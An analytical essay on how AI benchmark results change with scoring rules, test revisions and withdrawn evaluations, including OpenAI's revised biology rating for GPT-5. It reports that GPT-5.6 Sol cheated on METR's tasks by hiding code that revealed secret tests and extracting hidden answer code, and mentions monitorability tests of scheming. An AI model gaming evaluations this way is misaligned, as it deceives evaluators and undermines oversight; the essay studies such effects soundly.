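Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent configuration, which makes its score hard to compare with the others. Undetected leaks raise a score, so the top configuration is more likely than the others to have benefited from them. Rechecking it alone removes that benefit but leaves any leaks in the other scores. If another configuration had originally scored 74.3%, it would now appear to be the best, and nobody could tell whether it really was. Similarly, if Anthropic corrects only the highest point on a chart of score against computation, the curve will seem to flatten slightly earlier than it really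 does.

The headline comparison between the two Claude models is safer because Anthropic rechecked the best configuration of each. Opus 4.6 lost three single-agent answers, which lowered its score from 83.97% to 83.73%, and its lead over Sonnet 4.6 grew from 9.25 to 9.72 points. BrowseComp scores from other companies, or from Claude models that Anthropic didn't recheck, may still include leaked answers.

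### Refusals on the laboratory test

Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, and refusals can make it look less capable. On OpenAI's 60 questions about laboratory know-how, GPT-5.4 scores 65.0% if refusals get no credit and 83.8% if they count as successes. The experts' score is 80%, so the scoring rule determines whether the model falls below or above them. OpenAI reports the second score to avoid underestimating what a model knows.

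The gap of 18.8 points equals about 11 questions, and is more than three times the standard error of a score on a test this small. (83.8% isn't a whole number of questions out of 60, so OpenAI probably averaged several attempts.)

The first score measures the model as users encounter it. The second is an upper limit on its knowledge, which matters to anyone worried that an attacker might get around the refusals. Neither is a good estimate of how GPT-5.4 would do if it always answered. With four choices per question, even random guesses on the refused questions would raise its score to about 70%. If it did as well on those questions as on the ones it answered, it would score 65.0 / (100 − 18.8), or about 80%. That estimate could be too high, because the refused questions may be harder or more sensitive than the others.

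When refusals count as successes, a model that refused every question would score 100%. A new model's adjusted score can therefore rise because it answers more questions correctly or only because it refuses more often. Readers need to see the two scores together to tell which.

In April, OpenAI discussed the scores without credit for refusals and wrote that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were below the baseline. In July, it reported that GPT-5.6 Terra had the best score among the new models, 84.1% with credit for refusals. The chart beside that figure shows GPT-5.4 without the credit, which OpenAI explains in a note. A reader who missed the note would see a gain of about 19 points from GPT-5.4 to Terra, but the gain is 0.3 points when both models are scored by the same rule.

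A cleaner approach is to test a version of the model that seldom refuses. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, a snapshot with reduced refusals for its biology tests. Testers can then score actual answers instead of making an assumption about the missing ones, although the extra training that reduces refusals could also change the model's abilities.

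### METR and the cheating of GPT-5.6 Sol

The treatment of suspect answers changed the BrowseComp score by less than a point. METR found a far larger effect in June, when it used its software tasks to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol.

A time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task, runs the model on it six times, and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is one half. It does not measure how long the model can work by itself.

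METR also checks for cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them and decide on any new score. METR (2026) detected cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness. In some intermediate submissions, Sol hid code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

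METR normally counts a cheating run as a failure. It published the results of two other treatments as well:

| Cheating runs count as | METR's 50% time horizon for Sol | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

All three estimates come from the same runs, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks, so its odds of success are 9 to 1. On 16-hour tasks, it succeeds without cheating in 45% of runs, cheats in 30% and fails in 25%.

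If cheating counts as success, the model passes 75% of the 16-hour tasks, which is odds of 3 to 1. On METR's type of curve, each doubling of the task length divides the odds by the same amount. The odds fall from 9 to 1 at one hour to 3 to 1 at 16 hours, which is four doublings. Four more doublings bring them to even at 256 hours, which is the time horizon. If cheating counts as failure, the odds are already below even at 16 hours, and the time horizon is about 13 hours. Without the cheating runs, it is about 44 hours.

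The larger figures in this example depend on extending the curve far beyond the longest tasks, where a small change in its slope moves the crossing point a long way. METR's larger figures have the same weakness, and its website warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. (Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks in November.) Discarding Sol's cheating runs also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

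Counting cheating as failure probably understates Sol's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly, as Sonnet 4.6 did with five leaked problems. Counting it as success credits Sol with programming work it didn't do. Excluding attempts that involved cheating avoids bias only if Sol cheats equally often on tasks it could and couldn't solve, but a model might well cheat more when it is stuck.

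The 11.3-hour figure is the one to compare with METR's published results for older models, because METR scored those by the same rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. But the rule lowers the scores of models that cheat often more than those of models that rarely cheat, so two models with equal scores may not be equally able. METR adds that task wording and harness prompts can affect how often a model cheats. Different instructions could therefore change the time horizon even with the same weights and scoring rule.

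METR's older results have changed too. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, which keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. METR says on its website that the mistake affected its measurements, but not by how much or in which direction. Anyone comparing Sol with a time horizon recorded before that date should look up the current value first.

OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post on Sol, but METR states that it changed no conclusions as a result. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement of what Sol can do. It used other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI to reach its overall judgement that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models in software and research tasks.

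## July 2026: renamed, rebuilt and withdrawn evaluations

METR scored GPT-5.6 Sol's runs on the same tasks in three ways, whereas OpenAI changed its own tests in the GPT-5.6 card of July 2026. It renamed one safety category, merged two others, rebuilt its set of machine-learning competitions and replaced its hacking challenges. It also withdrew two tests of AI research ability, one of which turned out to contain problems that no model could have solved.

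### "Violence" becomes "gore"

OpenAI says the switch from "violence" to "gore" changed only the name, and the scores support this. The April violence scores and the new models' July gore scores are both consistent with a test of 65 conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.708 (46 safe answers out of 65), the cheaper Terra scored 0.600 (39), and Luna, the cheapest of the three, scored 0.585 (38). Readers can treat the July row as a continuation of the April one, although the scores had already shifted since December, before the name changed.

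The new name affects how people will read the scores. The policy for gore covers only graphic or gratuitously gory content. Requests for help with violence belong to "violent illicit behavior", where Luna scores 0.940. If the gore category were labeled "violence", readers could take Luna's score of 0.585 to mean that the model helps with violent acts about four times in ten. Gore was also the only category in which OpenAI said the new models differed from their predecessors, so a misleading name would have done the most harm there.

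In Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a plot labeled "Dishonesty rate" gives that model the highest value, 80.0%. The plot's title and the surrounding text suggest that it shows honesty instead, in which case the label makes the most honest model in the plot look like the least honest. If every answer counts as either honest or dishonest, the true dishonesty rate would then be 20%. A second plot, on hallucinations, seems to have the same problem. The reader who reported both plots had also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for mistakes in the card's plots, and it flagged the same two. It is unclear whether Anthropic has corrected them. Correcting the labels would not change any scores, so someone who compared only the numbers in two versions of the card would miss the correction.

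### One score for hate and harassment

OpenAI merged "hate" and "harassment" into one evaluation, called "hate", because the two overlapped.

If the merged test pools the old conversations, its score is the average of the two old scores, weighted by the number of conversations in each category. OpenAI doesn't publish those numbers. Suppose a model scores 90% on hate and 70% on harassment. With 100 conversations in each category, the merged score is 80%. With 300 on hate and 100 on harassment, it is 85%, and with the sizes reversed, it is 75%.

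The sizes of the categories can determine which model scores higher. In April, GPT-5.4 scored 0.943 on hate and 0.790 on harassment, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 and 0.822. If the two categories were pooled, GPT-5.4 would lead only if more than about 30% of the conversations came from the hate category.

Removing duplicates adds another unknown. Suppose the hate and harassment categories each have 100 conversations, 50 of which are in both, and a model gives 10 unsafe answers on hate and 30 on harassment. If all 10 unsafe answers on hate are in shared conversations, the merged test has 30 unsafe answers in 150 conversations, a score of 80%. If none of the unsafe answers are in shared conversations, the merged test has 40 and the score is 73%.

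The published scores don't fit any such merger.

| Model | Harassment, April | Hate, April | Merged "hate", July |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.706 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.810 | 0.927 | 0.927 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.790 | 0.943 | 0.943 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.822 | 0.868 | 1.000 |

The three older models' merged scores are identical to their old hate scores, which OpenAI probably copied. GPT-5.5's merged score is higher than both of its old scores. Pooling the same answers could not produce this, because an unsafe answer in either category would still be unsafe in the merged test. OpenAI must have tested GPT-5.5 again and changed something else as well.

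OpenAI may have fixed the grading of the translation requests that had lowered GPT-5.5's hate score in April. If the harassment category contained many of the same requests, the same fix could have raised both scores. This is an inference, since the company mentions only the merger.

The July row therefore seems to contain results from two different tests. It shows GPT-5.5 ahead of GPT-5.4 by 5.7 points, whereas in April GPT-5.5 was 7.5 points behind on hate. Neither gap is good evidence about the models. The four newest models, from GPT-5.5 to Luna, were probably scored on the same test, but their scores range only from 0.982 to 1.000, and 0.982 could mean just one unsafe answer out of about 55.

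### MLE-Bench Revised

A merged evaluation keeps at least some of the old material under the old rules, but OpenAI changed MLE-Bench's tasks, rules and scoring at the same time.

The original MLE-Bench has 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best machine-learning model. From 2025, OpenAI's cards used 30 of them, which OpenAI chose for interest and variety from those with manageable data and running times. A bronze medal or better counted as success. OpenAI built MLE-Bench Revised from 72 problems, keeping the most informative old tasks and replacing the rest with problems from 2025 and 2026, such as the Arc Institute's Virtual Cell Challenge.

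The new scoring reports a percentile and has no pass mark. OpenAI first uses a harness with extra computation to generate a range of solutions that do well on the hidden test data, then ranks each model's solution against them.

Medals and percentiles can rank the same two models differently. Suppose one model wins bronze in five of ten competitions, placing at the 60th percentile each time, and places at zero in the other five. A second model places at the 55th percentile in all ten, narrowly missing bronze each time. The first model leads by 50% to 0% on medals, but the second leads by 55 to 30 on average percentile.

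The comparison group has changed too. Bronze medals depend on how well human competitors did, but a percentile in the revised test depends on solutions from OpenAI's own harness. If OpenAI later replaces those solutions with stronger ones, every model's percentile will fall, even if nobody runs the models again.

Third, models may now submit up to three entries and see how each scores on the test data. If entries landed at random percentiles, a single entry would average the 50th percentile and the best of three would average the 75th. A model that learns from the feedback could gain more. OpenAI says that scores on the revised test are closer to the maximum than on the old one, but that the revised test is more informative.

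Readers cannot convert a score from the 30-competition version into a percentile on the new one. They can at least tell from the word "Revised" that the test has changed, as they can from "Lite" in PostTrainBench Lite, which tests how well a model can improve small language models. For the Lite version, OpenAI cut the time limit from ten hours to five.

Some changed tests have no such warning, including OpenAI's test of whether models overwrite a user's changes while working on a task. In earlier cards, OpenAI ran this test with extra instructions that encouraged caution, but it trained the GPT-5.6 models to do without them. In the July table, GPT-5.5 scores 0.88 for avoiding overwrites and Sol scores 0.83. OpenAI doesn't specify which instructions GPT-5.5 had. If it had the extra ones and Sol did not, the gap may come partly from the prompt.

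### Are OpenAI PRs and Monorepo-Bench the same test?

Monorepo-Bench, one of the two research tests that OpenAI withdrew in July, may have begun under another name. The GPT-5.2-Codex addendum of December 2025 reported results on "OpenAI PRs" (pull requests, the sets of code changes that programmers submit for review). Two months later, the GPT-5.3-Codex card listed Monorepo-Bench instead, without mentioning OpenAI PRs.

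The procedure is almost the same. A model receives a copy of the code from before a change and written instructions. It edits the files with command-line tools and Python, and succeeds only if the edited code passes all the hidden tests. In both versions, people wrote the prompts, tests and hints.

In December, OpenAI described the tasks as machine-learning research tasks taken directly from its internal pull requests. In February, it described them as "pull-request style contributions" to a large internal repository and classed them as software and research engineering. The change could be looser wording for the same tasks, or OpenAI may have added new ones written to resemble pull requests.

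The reported results don't establish whether Monorepo-Bench uses the same questions as OpenAI PRs. GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.2 Thinking scored the same in December, and in February OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as close to both. It is safest to conclude that Monorepo-Bench keeps the method of OpenAI PRs but may not keep its questions. Scores under the two names should share a trend line only if the models reported under both have the same scores.

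OpenAI withdrew Monorepo-Bench because it was becoming saturated, which usually means that scores are near the maximum. But in March, OpenAI had reported only 59.33% for GPT-5.4 and 54.00% for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, and in April it described GPT-5.5 as slightly better than the models it was compared with. A test can stop separating better models from weaker ones at 60% if the remaining tasks are faulty or far too hard. OpenAI doesn't say whether the remaining tasks had either problem, so readers can't tell whether 60% was a moderate result or close to the best possible one.

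### Hacking challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved

By spring 2026, OpenAI's old capture-the-flag challenges were saturated in the more usual sense, with GPT-5.4 scoring 88.23% at pass@12. In July, OpenAI moved to 63 challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex had seldom solved even with a lot of computation. The new set gave stronger models room to improve but biased comparisons with GPT-5.3-Codex.

Part of the bias comes from luck. Suppose GPT-5.3-Codex and a later model each have a 50% chance of solving any challenge in a large pool. The tester gives GPT-5.3-Codex four attempts at each challenge and keeps only the challenges it solved at most once. On average, four out of five of these have one success and the rest have none, so GPT-5.3-Codex's recorded success rate on them is 20%. The later model makes fresh attempts at the same challenges and scores 50%, although it is no better.

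New attempts by GPT-5.3-Codex would fix this and return its score to 50%, but they would not fix the bias that comes from real differences between models. Suppose two models can each solve 60 of 100 challenges every time, including 40 that both solve. If the tester keeps only the 40 challenges that the first model fails, the first model scores 0% however often it tries, while the second solves 20 of them and scores 50%. The scores would be reversed if the tester kept the challenges that the second model fails.

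The new set therefore exaggerates the progress from GPT-5.3-Codex to later models. It probably also puts GPT-5.4 at a disadvantage. OpenAI described GPT-5.4's hacking abilities as close to GPT-5.3-Codex's, so it may fail many of the same challenges.

The selection does not inflate Sol's score of 96.7%. The challenges are probably harder than average for Sol too, so it should do at least as well on the full pool. The score is good evidence that Sol can solve difficult challenges of this kind, but weak evidence of how much better it is than GPT-5.3-Codex. It also can't be compared directly with GPT-5.4's 88.23%, which comes from the old challenges.

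The Production Benchmarks have a similar bias. OpenAI built them around its existing models' failures, so those models look worse than later ones with different weaknesses. Testers could reduce the bias by choosing tasks that several unrelated models fail, or by judging difficulty by how long the tasks take people.

### GPT-5.2 Thinking's missing results on the cyber range

OpenAI's cyber range of simulated networks grew from two scenarios in April 2025 to five in August, 11 in December and 15 in February 2026. GPT-5.2 Thinking's pass rate fell from 63.6% in December to 47% in February and March, although it still passed every scenario it had passed in December.

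In December the model passed seven of 11 scenarios. The later tables show the same seven passes and four failures, with a dash for each of the four new scenarios. In a footnote to the March card, OpenAI explains that it had not fully tested the model on the new scenarios, that its testing suggested the model would probably fail them, and that it counted them as failures. The 47% is seven out of 15, which OpenAI calls a lower bound. If the model had passed all four new scenarios, it would have scored 73.3%, the same as GPT-5.4.

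OpenAI's assumption is reasonable, because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex both failed all four. But anyone who copies the 47% into another table without the footnote presents an assumption as a measurement. The results are easier to compare when the old and new scenarios are in separate columns.

| Model | The 11 older scenarios | The four new ones | Published rate for all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
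| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 9 (81.8%) | 0 | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 7 (63.6%) | no results | 47% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 (72.7%) | 0 | 53.33% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 (90.9%) | 2 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 (90.9%) | 1 | 73.33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 (100%) | 3 | 93.33% |

The pass rate on the older scenarios was 64% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 91% for GPT-5.4, a gain of 27 points. The published rates for all 15 scenarios give almost the same gain, 26 points. But comparing GPT-5.2 Thinking's December rate with GPT-5.4's March rate gives a gain of only ten points, because the March test included harder scenarios.

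OpenAI had also changed one of the older scenarios, Leaked Token. GPT-5.2-Codex passed it in December by a route OpenAI had not intended, and OpenAI closed that route before the February card. GPT-5.2-Codex still has a pass in the February table, probably from the old version. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 both failed the scenario, perhaps because the easier route was closed. Without its pass on Leaked Token, GPT-5.2-Codex would also have seven out of 15. In its February commentary, OpenAI credits GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with solving the scenario, but its table lists that model as failing and GPT-5.2-Codex as passing.

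OpenAI had made an earlier change to the range in August 2025, when it raised the number of attempts from 16 to 30 for the easier scenarios. ChatGPT agent, released that July, then solved one of these scenarios after failing it in all 16 of its earlier attempts. It succeeded once in 30 attempts, and a model with that success rate would fail 16 times in a row 58% of the time. OpenAI published the old and new results and explained the difference, which is more than it did for most of the restated results in its later cards.

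Missing tasks matter less when the tester publishes the counts. Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and devices. According to the July card, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges and GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 205. The totals differ because some devices were not always available. If Sol's 197 challenges were all among GPT-5.5's 205, counting the other eight as failures would lower Sol's rate only from 9.6% to 9.3%, still well above GPT-5.5's 5.4%.

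The cyber range is not on the July card's list of cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI gives no reason in that section. GPT-5.5 had passed 14 of the 15 scenarios in April, so the range could no longer show much improvement.

### OpenAI-Proof Q&A

OpenAI-Proof Q&A consists of 20 research or engineering problems that each delayed a major project at OpenAI by at least a day. The model receives the code and the experiment's records, and gets credit only if it explains the cause of the problem, for example why a training run suddenly performed worse than expected.

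In the GPT-5 card of August 2025, the best score was 2%. The later scores were still in single figures.

| Card | Model | Score | Successes, if there were 120 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 Thinking | 2% | 2 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.2-Codex | 8.33% | 10 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 4.16% | 5 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 mini | 7.5% | 9 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 5.8% | 7 |

OpenAI doesn't publish the number of attempts, but all five scores are consistent with six attempts at each problem, or 120 in total. If so, GPT-5.4 mini beat the larger GPT-5.4 by four successes, which could easily be luck.

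In July, OpenAI withdrew the test after its review found that some problems "were not solvable under test conditions", which made the results harder to interpret. OpenAI does not describe the faults or say how many problems had them, but a model might, for example, lack a file that the original engineers had. OpenAI had already labelled the test "v0" in an appendix to the March card, so it may have been planning a replacement by then.

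The number of faulty problems determines what the old scores mean. If u of the 20 problems were unsolvable, a model's score on the others would be

score on solvable problems = published score × 20 / (20 − u)

Excluding five unsolvable problems would raise GPT-5.2-Codex's score from 8.33% to 11%, and excluding ten would raise it to 17%. In the extreme case, if all ten of its successes came from two problems, six on one and four on the other, and the remaining 18 were unsolvable, its score on the solvable problems would be 83%. OpenAI's word "some" suggests far fewer than 18 unsolvable problems, but the published scores don't rule out that many.

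The low scores are therefore still evidence of limited ability only if most of the problems were sound. That seems likely, and if so, the models failed nearly all of the sound problems. But the scores no longer support the stronger claim that models fail more than nine in ten of the problems that delay OpenAI's engineers, because flaws in the test caused some of the failures.

OpenAI had used OpenAI-Proof Q&A, together with other tests, to conclude that its models had not reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement. The other tests looked less reassuring. The April card reports a median score of 50.5% for GPT-5.5 on a test of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, while no model in that card scored above 5.8% on OpenAI-Proof Q&A. Without the OpenAI-Proof Q&A results, the evidence for limited ability comes from tests in which models already do a good part of the work. The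 March and April cards still show the old percentages, with no warning about the faulty problems.

### Tests withdrawn after a new model did badly

OpenAI gave a fuller explanation when it dropped two tests of monitorability, which is how well a monitor model can identify what another model is doing from its written reasoning. GPT-5.4 had done much worse than GPT-5 on both. In the Anti-Scheming test, the monitor checked for suspicious behaviour in general, while the answer grader checked for one particular kind. In the Memory test, the monitor detected that the model had used a hint in its reasoning, but the grader often found no effect on the answer. OpenAI concluded that flaws in the tests probably caused much of the decline and said it would leave them out until it had better versions.

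The reasons are plausible, but if a developer examines a test closely only when its new model does badly, it will find the errors that hurt the model and miss those that help it. Over time, new models' scores on the remaining tests would be inflated. In April, though, OpenAI examined two other declines in monitorability, for GPT-5.5, and concluded that both were real.

### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

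SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems from the o1 card, was itself a repaired version of an earlier test, SWE-bench. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from the original and kept 500 that seemed fair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it in February.

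The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the problems were limiting the score, OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

In 49 of these, the tests accept only one way of writing the solution. One test, for example, looks for a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem description, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests check for things that aren't in the description. One description covers a single bug, but its tests check the fixes for three. The remaining seven have other faults.

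The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI examined only problems that o3 had trouble with, and those are more likely to be faulty. At least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4%, are faulty. If no model could solve these without already knowing the answer, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

Some models had memorized the answers, because the problems come from public software projects whose code and discussions often end up in training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning drew on memorized release notes for the software. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score.

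To see whether other companies' models had the same advantage, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems for up to 15 turns each. All three reproduced details of some problems or their official solutions. Gemini gave the exact code change for one problem from its identification number alone. GPT-5 could see the solutions and could have given them away, so OpenAI used a second model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

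Strict tests make a model look worse than it is, and remembered solutions make it look better. The net effect depends on the model's training data, which outsiders can't inspect, so nobody can correct the old scores by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

The old scores also come from different versions of the test. For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI used the 477 of 500 problems that worked on its own systems and averaged four attempts at each. OpenAI measured the 74.9% in GPT-5's launch post at a lower verbosity setting than the score in the card. If the 74.9% also comes from the 477 problems, the score on all 500 would have been between 71.5% and 76.1%, a range nearly as wide as the six-month rise.

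OpenAI still uses problems from SWE-bench Verified to test whether models can control the wording of their reasoning. The benchmark's faults matter less for this test because it doesn't depend on whether the code works.

To replace the old coding test, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI found signs that models had seen some of these tasks too, but fewer of them, and no model could reproduce a complete solution word for word. OpenAI later reported that the best models' scores on the test's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so it may not remain useful for much longer than the old test did.

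## 2026: when a revision changes a risk judgement

In March 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-5's biology rating. It had treated the model as High capability since August 2025, but concluded that the model had never reached that level. In July, OpenAI withdrew OpenAI-Proof Q&A, which had provided some of the evidence for a risk rating, but it did not change that rating.

### GPT-5 loses its High rating

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the help must go beyond what the tools of 2021 offered.

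When OpenAI released GPT-5, it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met this definition, but it applied the High safeguards as a precaution. On 17 March 2026, OpenAI added an appendix to the GPT-5.4 card for the launch of a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini. In it, the company wrote that a new study provided "compelling evidence that GPT-5 in fact did not reach High capability in biology". OpenAI's later, stronger models kept their High ratings. The introduction to GPT-5's card still gives the August rating and doesn't mention the change.

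### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to both the internet and AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which ran without their usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked.

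The tasks imitated the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but with harmless materials. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions for reaching them. The main outcome was whether a participant completed three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.059). Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant (79.7% against 62.5%).

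So few people finished that the main comparison could not reliably detect moderate effects. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Given five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 (17%) for a statistically significant result, about two and a half times the internet group's rate. The researchers calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

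Hong and colleagues therefore also combined the results of all five tasks in the trial, which included pipetting and measuring RNA, in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true factor has a 95% probability of being in that range, given the data and the model's assumptions. They put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, 21 of which were each reached by more people in the AI group.

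After the trial ended, but before the researchers knew who had been in which group, they cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original figure. They said participants had received too little DNA to reach the old target, and set the new one to match what their own staff achieved.

### How well the trial supports OpenAI's conclusion

OpenAI argued that the participants had long access to the best models of three companies, without safety classifiers, but did no better on the main outcome than people with a good internet connection. If these models together gave novices no significant advantage, GPT-5 alone presumably would not either.

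A problem with this argument is that GPT-5 came out on 7 August, the day of session 28. Participants could use it in at most 12 of the 39 sessions, so the trial mostly measured older models. OpenAI describes the models in the study as "at or below the capability of GPT-5", and if most were weaker, the result may understate how much GPT-5 helps.

OpenAI also doesn't say how much help is "meaningful". If the uncertainty in the pooled estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits the published figures well, there is about a 13% chance that AI at least doubles a novice's success rate on a typical task. Benefits could also compound across tasks, so that a factor of 1.42 on each of three independent tasks would give a factor of 2.9. There is no sign of this in the trial, where the same statistical model gives a factor of 1.32 for the three main tasks.

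Real attackers might try harder than the trial's paid volunteers. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. OpenAI accepts that people might do better under "more optimized conditions" but says this is not the relevant standard. That is debatable, because OpenAI's definition of High concerns what a model can provide, and a determined attacker would try to create those conditions. However, participants who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, which gives OpenAI's position some support.

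The standard of proof changed too. In August 2025, OpenAI rated GPT-5 High without definitive evidence that it was. In March 2026, it concluded that the evidence "does not support" a High rating. Yet in the same card it rated GPT-5.4 High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had the dangerous capability. By that standard, the trial would have to rule out a meaningful benefit from GPT-5, and it doesn't, because its interval extends to 2.62. The trial makes it more likely that GPT-5 was below High, but OpenAI's statement that it "did not reach" High is stronger than the evidence supports.

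Published criticism of the decision is hard to find. The closest is a caution from Hong and colleagues that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". Their funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI helped to found. The forum had a representative on the advisory board and advised on the design, but had no authority over it. Registering the main outcome in advance and hiding group assignments from the assessors also left less room for influence.

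OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (December 2025) reported that GPT-5 had made a DNA-cloning protocol 79 times as efficient. This result is compatible with the reclassification, because a model can help experts, who notice its mistakes, and still do little for beginners. In the trial, the models often gave novices wrong sequences and reagents for cloning. OpenAI's experiment did not test novices, and Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) reported that it took place in a tightly controlled setting with a harmless system.

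### GPT-5.4 mini

The new view of GPT-5 immediately affected the rating of GPT-5.4 mini, which OpenAI placed below High because its biology skills were "closely comparable" to those of GPT-5. OpenAI compared the two models on four tests and gave the newer one a second score that counts refusals as successes. GPT-5 didn't need this adjustment because OpenAI had tested it largely without safety restrictions.

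| Test | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 mini, refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 41.91% | 46.5% | 47.0% |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published protocols) | 36.73% | 33.64% | 34.24% |
| Laboratory know-how (60 questions) | 74.33% | 71.67% | 77.77% |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 32.75% | 31.91% | 33.11% |

GPT-5.4 mini is behind GPT-5 on three of the four tests by the first score and ahead on three of the four by the second. Neither count means much, because the gaps are small relative to their standard errors. The largest gap, on virology, is 4.6 points on 350 questions, or 5.1 with the adjustment, and its standard error is about 3.7 points if the two models' results are independent. The gaps on the other tests are smaller relative to their standard errors, so "closely comparable" is a fair description.

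OpenAI's argument is weak where it infers similar effects on novices from similar test scores. OpenAI quoted the researchers' conclusion that there is a gap between benchmarks and real-world usefulness, then used benchmarks to apply the trial's result to a model that no participant had used. Two models with equal scores could differ in how clearly they explain things to a beginner. Still, two models that perform so similarly on four tests seem unlikely to differ greatly in how much they help in the real world.

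OpenAI could have made a better argument from the thresholds. With refusals counted as successes, GPT-5.4 mini beats the expert benchmark only on virology, as GPT-5 does. It falls less than two questions short of the 80% benchmark on laboratory know-how and 3.3 points short of the 36.4% benchmark on TroubleshootingBench. The full-size GPT-5.4, which OpenAI rated High, beats the benchmark on three of the four tests, but only on virology if refusals don't count as successes. The distinction between the two models therefore depends on how OpenAI counts refusals.

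OpenAI did not go on to give all its smaller models low ratings. In May, its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reported that the model was the first of the company's faster Instant models to be rated High in biology. In July, OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models High, including Luna, the cheapest. It added that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion, so these ratings could also be revised.

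### What GPT-5's new rating does to other comparisons

In April, OpenAI reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found no broad increase in security-relevant biological capabilities from a "helpful-only" version of GPT-5 (one trained to comply with requests) to GPT-5.5. Someone who knew only GPT-5's August rating would take this to mean that GPT-5.5 was about as capable as a High model, but after the March revision, the comparison is with a model below High.

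By the reasoning OpenAI applied to GPT-5.4 mini, the finding could even support a lower rating for GPT-5.5. But the US centre looked at help for biology experts, and the High threshold concerns novices. OpenAI's own tests also showed progress after GPT-5. GPT-5.4 scored 50.37% on virology, for example, 8.5 points more than GPT-5.

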